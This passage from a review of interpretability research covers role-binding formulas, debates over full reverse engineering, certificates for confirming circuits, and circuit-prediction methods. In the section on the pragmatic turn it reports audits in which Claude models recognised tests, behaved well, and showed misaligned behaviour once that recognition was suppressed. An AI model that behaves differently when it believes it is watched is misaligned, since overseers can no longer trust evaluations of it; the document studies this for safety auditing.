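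The main test used GPT-OSS-20b, a language model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, logic puzzles, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. For the part of the prompt that varied, McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's activations at every layer with values from the formula. The best version of the formula assumed that each token's activations encode that token and all earlier ones, with task-specific roles. With this version, accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the unmodified model's on all six tasks.

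They also tried 31 kinds of edit, which produced the expected answer 90.3% of the time on average. In "−2 + 3 * −4", for example, changing the stored 3 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Other edits moved an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject. Editing the activations at an item's own token was usually enough to swap it for another item. Moving an item to a new role worked much less well unless the researchers edited other tokens too. The model therefore seems to store an item's identity mostly at its own token and the structure of the input across more tokens.

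A formula that really combines items with roles should also work for combinations it was not fitted on. The formula beat a strong guessing baseline on such combinations in every task except arithmetic. For arithmetic, the fitted formula may just be a list of separate vectors, such as one for "7 as the first number" and another for "7 as the second".

This is strong evidence that a distributed code can have a compact description, but the formula covers only part of the computation. McCoy and colleagues don't try to explain how the network produces these vectors, and don't claim that the network carries out the multiplication. The roles come from rules the researchers wrote, so the formula can't explain how the model identifies which noun is the subject. It also doesn't cover how the rest of the network does the sum or rewrites the sentence.

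McCoy and colleagues conclude from another experiment that the model follows the formula only approximately. In that experiment, a separate network learned to reconstruct complex sentences from the model's activation at the final full stop. For a middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 71% of sentences from the real activations and 96% from the activations the formula produced. A researcher who relied on the formula could therefore underestimate how often the model makes mistakes. The main test doesn't show whether this would happen, because it counted right answers and didn't check whether the formula reproduced the model's errors.

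### Is full reverse engineering still a sensible goal?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers should study neural networks from the top down. They regard networks as complex systems, with many parts linked by many weak connections. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following single molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think interpretability researchers should likewise start from higher-level patterns. Their preferred method, representation engineering, looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them, for example to make a model more honest.

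They also argue that because a large model's weights take up terabytes, a paragraph can't capture everything the model does. If it could, developers could probably build a far smaller model that did the same. A short explanation has to leave something out, often the rare cases where risks arise.

The first half of this argument counts against explaining a whole model briefly, but not against explaining one behaviour. The worry about rare cases is more serious. The arithmetic rules barely distinguish the sums the model gets wrong from those it gets right, and the 2022 IOI circuit missed most of GPT-2 small's errors. But high-level patterns are also compressed descriptions, so they could miss rare cases too.

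Hendrycks and Hiscott add that models often keep most of their behaviour after losing entire layers, which they take as a sign that organisation matters more than individual components. But backup components would also let a model keep its behaviour, and each backup could have a clear role.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction for more practical reasons. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say that near-complete reverse engineering still feels far out of reach, and that the field's useful results have come from very incomplete understanding. One of their examples is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, but it was recognising them as tests. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, without needing a full circuit for it, and the rate of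 misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

Nanda and colleagues now measure progress by results on concrete tasks. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong. They don't claim that ambitious reverse engineering is useless or should stop. Their decision is evidence about how much effort that work takes and how fast it advances, but only weak evidence about whether networks have mechanisms that people could understand.

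Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by splitting them into interpretable parts. It now favours work that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months, and descriptions at other levels of abstraction. This is partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so what they do write may reveal less. Lindsey says a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

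*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. The tool starts with two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

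During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers supported this finding with independent methods, which mattered because training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. The forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace a description to a particular part of the activation, and that the translator can make things up.

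*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal post by an OpenAI researcher, defends reverse engineering by comparing it to using a debugger instead of printing out a few values and guessing what a program is doing. The post also argues that understanding why a safety method works helps people predict when it might fail on future models. As evidence of progress, it cites circuits in weight-sparse models that explain behaviours about as complex as IOI with only half a dozen attention channels and neurons. But those models were built to be interpretable, and the post concedes that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest available tests.

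A commenter on the post thinks full understanding is unattainable, because being certain of any answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. Good but uncertain answers are a more realistic goal, but the commenter points out that self-repair and negative heads make even these hard to get.

Another defence is that a distributed computation can still be readable. Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts through many neurons that mostly make sense individually. Cammarata wants researchers to study a network's own neurons directly and use AI agents to run experiments on them at scale. This defence is a good answer to the claim that distribution makes networks unreadable, but a weaker one to the problem of size, because an explanation that only a team of agents can keep track of doesn't give a person much understanding. People can follow the explanation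 of arithmetic because the thousands of neurons involved fall into a few kinds, but the neurons behind other behaviours may not group so neatly.

### What is lost without a list of parts

These explanations support different predictions:

| Explanation | What it helps a researcher predict | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Small circuit | Which components the behaviour depends on, and sometimes a new kind of failure | Rare cases and backup routes |
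| Sum of simple rules | Which neurons matter for a given sum | Which sums the model will get wrong |
| Role-binding formula | The new answer after an item is changed or moved | How the network builds and uses the encoding |
| Direction for a trait | How behaviour shifts when the direction is strengthened or removed | What makes the trait appear |
| Text translation | What the model may be representing, such as that it is in a test | Whether the text is true, and what the model does with the information |

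The arithmetic explanation includes a list of parts, though a very long one. The last three explanations don't identify which components perform the computation, which makes it harder to predict how the model will fail. Gao and colleagues could predict that their sparse model would make bracket mistakes in long lists only because they knew how its parts worked together. They could not have predicted this failure from a direction for "nested list" or a sentence stating that the model had detected one.

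Without a list of components, it is also harder to tell whether the model has another way to do the same thing. Suppose a developer suppresses a direction associated with a dangerous skill and the model stops showing the skill. The model may have lost the skill, or it may still have a route to it that the test prompts didn't trigger. A developer who knows only the direction has to keep trying new prompts, while one who knows the components involved can look for others that do the same job and ablate them together.

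## Can a test tell in advance where a circuit will be found?

Searching for a circuit can take millions of interventions, and researchers usually start without knowing whether a small circuit exists. A test that reliably predicted this would save much of that work. It would also be good evidence that researchers understand why networks localise some computations and spread out others.

Suppose a researcher plans to study subject-verb agreement in a model that nobody has examined. The researcher could try to predict four things: whether a few attention heads are enough for the task, which heads they are, how many interventions it will take to confirm this, and what the model will do under an intervention that nobody has tried. Getting one right doesn't guarantee getting the others right. For example, a method may be very good at picking out the heads in models that have a small circuit and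 still be useless for telling which models have one.

### What it costs to confirm a circuit

Cost is the best understood of the four. He and colleagues studied claims such as "some set of at most three heads makes the output follow the second prompt on more than 90% of prompt pairs". A researcher tests the claim on random prompt pairs and may stop at any time to declare it confirmed. They call the stopping rule a certificate if its chance of confirming a false claim is at most α, whatever the network's mechanism. A certificate that is sure to confirm a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

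log(1/α) / *D*

interventions, where log is the natural logarithm. *D* is the information distance from the network to the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false. It measures how much evidence against that alternative one intervention provides on average.

If the best set of heads succeeds at a rate μ and the threshold is τ, the nearest alternative is a network in which this set succeeds at a rate of exactly τ. Then

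*D* = μ log(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

If the true success rate is 93% and the threshold is 90%, each success is 0.93/0.90 = 1.033 times as likely under the true rate as under the threshold rate, and each failure is 0.07/0.10 = 0.7 times as likely. Failures are rarer, but each one is stronger evidence against the claim than a success is for it, so the two nearly cancel. The log of the likelihood ratio therefore averages 0.0055 per intervention. With α = 0.05, these logs must add up to log(20), or about 3, so confirming the claim takes at least 540 interventions.

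| True success rate | Minimum average number of interventions (threshold 90%, α = 0.05) |
|---|---|
| 99% | 42 |
| 95% | 180 |
| 93% | 540 |
| 91% | 5,200 |
| 90.1% | 540,000 |

Close to the threshold, the work required grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap one tenth as large takes about 100 times as much work. The formula doesn't include the number of heads in the set. A few hard cases can therefore take up most of the work. Among the true claims that He and colleagues drew from the ten Pythia-160m runs and their checkpoints, the 1% that required the most work accounted for 54% of the total minimum work.

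If *D* is zero, no amount of data is enough to tell two networks apart. He and colleagues constructed a recurrent network of four noisy units and a simple chain of units that respond identically to their inputs after a fixed delay. No one could distinguish them from their inputs and responses alone, but recording one internal unit distinguished them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Because two networks can behave identically and have different mechanisms, a forecast based only on outputs can't be right about every network, though it might still be right more often than chance.

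### How a certificate works

A simplified certificate shows why a researcher can check the result after every prompt. The researcher starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.033 after each success and by 0.7 after each failure, and stops when it reaches 20. If the true success rate is only 90%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.033 + 0.1 × 0.7 ≈ 1, so the score does not grow on average. A standard theorem then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to one in 20.

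These factors assume a success rate of 93%, but the researcher doesn't know the true rate. The real certificate averages the scores for many possible rates and for several candidate sets of heads. In the live audits, the first candidate gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/6, the third 1/12 and so on. If the third set is the good one, its own score has to reach 240 instead of 20, which less than doubles the minimum amount of testing. The amount of testing a search needs therefore depends on how high it ranks the right set rather than on how many sets there are.

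Relying on an ordinary estimate is much riskier than using the certificates, because the best of many candidates often scores well by chance. In six GPT-2-style models, He and colleagues tested every candidate set on the same 100 prompts and accepted a claim if any set beat the threshold. They accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time, and 16% of the time with 2,000 prompts. The certificates confirmed no false claims in 3,600 simulated audits of the same models.

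*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies similar statistics to the score of a circuit that someone has already proposed. Suppose a researcher fixes the number of tests in advance and wants a fidelity score between 0 and 1 to be accurate to within ε, with an error probability of δ. A conservative formula gives log(2/δ)/(2ε²) tests, or about 4,600 for an accuracy of two percentage points at δ = 0.05. In Asiaee's experiments, methods that use low variation in the scores reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30.

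Asiaee also lets the researcher look for failures during the evaluation. For example, the researcher can draw half of the interventions from the intended population and half from wherever the circuit seems weakest, then weight each result so that the final score still describes the intended population. The claim has to specify that population, because a circuit that works when 10% of its variables are swapped may fail when half are.

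### Audits with a predicted price

He and colleagues tested whether they could predict these costs in the seven instruction-tuned models whose circuit sizes they measured, across 16 combinations of model and task. Each audit had five stages:

1. Search for promising sets of heads on 256 prompt pairs.
2. Run a pilot of the best sets on up to 4,000 further pairs.
3. Register the claims, the candidate sets and the predicted cost in a file.
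4. Test each claim on new prompt pairs until the certificate confirms it or the budget runs out.
5. Measure the success rate of each confirmed set on thousands of further pairs.

They registered 224 claims at seven thresholds from 50% to 98% and tested all but one, which would have exceeded its budget. The certificates confirmed 220 claims, after between 32 and 45,329 interventions each, and every confirmed set also passed its threshold in the final stage. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 196 of the 220 claims (89%). The ranges were meant to contain 80% of outcomes, so they may have been slightly too wide. The number of interventions was typically about three times the theoretical minimum.

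The three failures also fit the theory. All were at the 98% threshold in the smallest model, where the sets that the audits tested most had success rates of 98.04% to 98.10%. If those were the true rates, the audits would need at least about 730,000 interventions at 98.04% and 115,000 at 98.10%, and the budget was 200,000. The 220 successes are weaker evidence than 220 independent results would be, because many of the claims concern the same model and task at different thresholds.

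These audits are good evidence that a pilot can predict how many interventions a claim will take to certify, but not that anyone can predict which tasks have small circuits. He et al. registered a claim only if a set had already beaten the threshold by more than 0.2 percentage points in the pilot, so they made each forecast after finding the circuit. By then the search and pilot had used eight million interventions, about 24 times as many as the certificates did.

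The opposite claim, that no small set is enough, needs a different test. One good set can confirm that three heads suffice, but confirming that two don't requires evidence against every single head and every pair. Two failures are enough to dismiss most sets, because a set with a true success rate of at least 90% fails twice in a row at most 1% of the time. In Qwen2.5 3B, ruling out all 165,600 pairs took about 331,000 interventions. Testing more pairs doesn't raise the risk of confirming a false claim, because if the claim is false, some particular set works, and the test would have to dismiss that set. All 118 claims of this kind passed.

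### Predicting which parts belong to the circuit

Most search methods start over for each model and task. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) instead trained one network to propose circuits for models and tasks it had not seen. They represent a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers and whose connections are the possible paths between them. For each connection, their network receives gradients and the activations from a prompt and an altered version of it, then scores how likely the connection is to belong to the circuit.

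Training this network requires models whose circuits are known. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for ordinary transformers, so they used transformers with a circuit built in. A programmer writes a short program whose steps correspond to transformer operations, and a compiler turns it into weights. A new transformer then learns to perform the same steps with more natural-looking weights. Tan and colleagues used 25 such cases for development and held back 16 for the final test, keeping related cases in the same set.

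In the median held-out case, the method had an AUROC of 0.946. This is roughly the probability that a random connection in the circuit scores higher than a random one outside it, so guessing would give 0.5. The middle half of the cases ranged from 0.841 to 0.980. A method that the researchers fitted separately to each case reached 0.950, which suggests that learning from other cases can work about as well as learning from the case itself.

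Even with a high AUROC, finding a circuit can take a lot of searching. Suppose a model has 1,000 connections and 20 of them form the circuit. With an AUROC of 0.946, a circuit connection ranks below about 53 of the 980 connections outside the circuit, on average. The scores would shorten the search considerably, but most of the 20 top-ranked connections could still be wrong.

Tan and colleagues expected the graph to help because two paths into the same component can interact, so one path's importance may depend on the other. When they removed the exchange of information between neighbouring connections, the median fell only to 0.926. Most of the method's success therefore seems to come from each connection's own activations and gradients.

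Every model in this benchmark was deliberately given a circuit. The method always returns a ranking, and the experiment doesn't show what scores it would give a model without a small circuit. The results suggest that the method can predict where a circuit will be found in a small artificial model that contains one. Whether it transfers to ordinary language models is untested.

### Predicting when to look

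A researcher with access to checkpoints from training can also choose when to search. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, recommends analyzing a model shortly after a capability appears, before the model develops interchangeable copies of the circuit's parts. This rule is based on the theory that a circuit's last missing parts have to form together, and that a nearly complete circuit brings almost no benefit.

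Dong's procedure ablates one head at a time soon after a capability appears and keeps the heads whose removal destroys it. In blind runs, where the procedure received only a score for the behaviour, it recovered the known circuit in 10 of 11 combinations of capability and model size. Soon after copying appeared, the two smallest models each had two individually necessary heads. In the smallest, these were the expected previous-token head and induction head. By the end of training, no single head was necessary in the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, where accuracy stayed at 95% whichever head was removed.

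The blind runs show that the procedure works on capabilities whose circuits researchers already know. They give little evidence about whether early dissection would find a circuit for a new capability, or correctly indicate that there isn't one. The copying example also compares smaller, younger models with larger, older ones, so some of the difference may come from size. Removing three heads together still destroyed the ability, so the late circuit could still be detected. Testing groups of heads at the end of training may therefore be an alternative to testing single heads early.

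Another of Dong's results is weaker than it looks because of how Dong selected the cases. In 32 combinations of model, checkpoint and capability, removing one part of the circuit left a median of 17% of the capability, while removing a random other head left all of it. Dong chose these 32 from 120 combinations because the capability was present and at least two heads were individually necessary. A circuit with backups or many small contributions would have had no such heads, so it would have been excluded.

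The IOI circuit in the original Pythia-160m run grew during training, which gives some independent support for looking for circuits early. But the circuit also shrank at times, so an earlier checkpoint isn't always simpler. Because heads can change roles, a researcher who wants to explain the finished model still has to test an early circuit in that model.

Dong also predicts when a capability will appear. In five Pythia models, the training step at which induction reached half its full strength was 1.241 times the step at which the attention of the best previous-token head did. If the head's attention reached that point at step 800, induction would reach it at about step 990. Dong used this fixed ratio to predict the timing in six other models, with a median error of 5%. Five of the six were Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the same data, so they were not very different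 from the first five. The ratio in OLMo-1B, which is from another model family, was 1.244.

A control makes this result more convincing. When Dong predicted the timing from randomly chosen heads, the error was 42.5%, about the same as guessing, compared with 8.7% for the previous-token head. However, the forecast requires knowing which head to watch. It can predict when a capability will appear if researchers already know its mechanism, but not whether an unfamiliar capability will have a small circuit.

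### Predicting what an intervention will do

A researcher who correctly locates a circuit may still not know where to intervene. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues tested this for factual knowledge in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They located facts with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence and then restores the activations of one layer at a time to see which layers bring back the right answer. They then edited the weights of different layers to replace the fact with a new one. If the tracing had found where the model stores a fact, edits should have worked best in the layers it identified.

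The tracing results gave no useful guidance on which layer to edit to override a fact. In one variant of the editing task, they had some relationship to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better. One explanation is that restoring an activation shows that the layer can pass on the old answer, while an edit only needs some route by which it can insert a new one. Makelov and colleagues found that this route may be one the model doesn't normally use.

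Researchers can use mechanisms to predict the effects of interventions. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long lists would cause bracket mistakes, and Dong correctly predicted the effects of resetting certain weights before retraining. A small model that trains too long on ordinary text can lose the ability to learn induction later, even when its new training text contains many repeated passages. Dong proved in a simplified model that the cause lies in the attention patterns, because heads become committed to other tasks. Dong therefore predicted that resetting the query and key weights, which determine those patterns, would restore the ability to learn induction, while resetting the weights that determine what the heads copy would not.

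Dong tested this in six copies of Pythia-70M that had lost the ability. All six recovered it when Dong reset the query and key weights, but none did after the other reset or with no reset. Dong already knew that resetting all the attention weights worked, so the new prediction was only about which of them mattered. Dong also predicted that the delay in learning a withheld capability would level off the longer it was withheld, but the delay kept growing until the model no longer learned the capability at all.

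These predictions came from an explanation of how the parts work together. Causal tracing finds a location without such an explanation, which may be why it was a poor guide to editing. There are too few cases to be sure of this, and researchers may be more likely to publish predictions that came true.

### How to test a forecast of localisation

Nobody seems to have published a study that predicts how localised the circuits for unfamiliar tasks will be before searching for them. Such a test is feasible with existing tools, at least for small models.

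The test must predict an outcome that a search can confirm or rule out. A good choice is whether some set of at most two heads succeeds on more than 90% of prompt pairs. Pythia-160m has few enough pairs of heads to check them all. It has 487,344 sets of three, and a model with 576 heads has almost 32 million, so raising the limit soon makes it hard to show that no set succeeds. Some cases will be too close to 90% to decide within the budget. The researcher should say beforehand how to count these, and should also report the best success rate, which doesn't change abruptly at 90%.

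The score could be based on the number of different answers that the heads have to convey, which might explain why the search found small sets for agreement but not for induction. It could also be based on how strongly gradients concentrate on a few heads. The model's confidence might help too, as a possible sign of redundancy. The researcher can tune the formula on some tasks but has to register it, with its cut-off, before intervening on any of the others, because otherwise the score could simply record the result of a small search.

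The test needs whole tasks that were not used in tuning, because new prompts for a familiar task would be too easy. It also needs several training runs of the same model. A score computed from the task alone gives every run the same forecast, so it can't explain differences between runs. But ten runs on one task are not ten independent tests of whether the score works for new tasks.

The results of He and colleagues show how high the base rate can be. Across ten Pythia-160m runs and four tasks, their search found a sufficient set of at most two heads in 11 of 40 cases. Always answering "no" would be right 29 times, and giving the usual answer for each task ("yes" for IOI, "no" for the other three) would be right 31 times. A score that was right in 30 cases would sound accurate but would do worse than guessing by task. With a limit of five heads instead of two, the task alone would predict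 all 40 answers.

A score also needs to be compared with a control that can't contain the information the score is meant to measure, such as Dong's random heads. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values did almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

Finally, a failed search has to be good evidence that no circuit exists. For single heads and pairs, the certificates of He and colleagues can establish that no sufficient set exists, at a stated error rate. For larger sets, the researcher could first run the search on models with built-in circuits, like those of Tan and colleagues, to learn how often it misses one. Suppose half of all tasks have a small circuit. If the search finds 90% of the circuits that exist, a failure lowers the probability of a circuit from 50% to 9%. If it finds half,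 the probability falls only to 33%. The people who run the search shouldn't know the forecasts either, or they may look harder where they expect to succeed.

Finding 20 unrelated tasks that a model as small as Pythia-160m does well would be harder than getting enough computing power. He and colleagues needed 6 to 26 seconds on a laptop's graphics processor to search one checkpoint of that model for one task, so 20 tasks in ten runs would take at most an hour and a half. Ruling out pairs would take longer, though most pairs need little more than two interventions. With 20 tasks, someone who answered at random would get at least 15 right only about 2% of the time, but the score would still have to beat the base rate.

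If a score predicted the differences between tasks but not between training runs, that would suggest that localisation depends partly on what a task requires and partly on accidents of training that the score doesn't measure. If it predicted both, the next step would be to change whatever the score measures and see whether the size of the circuit also changes.
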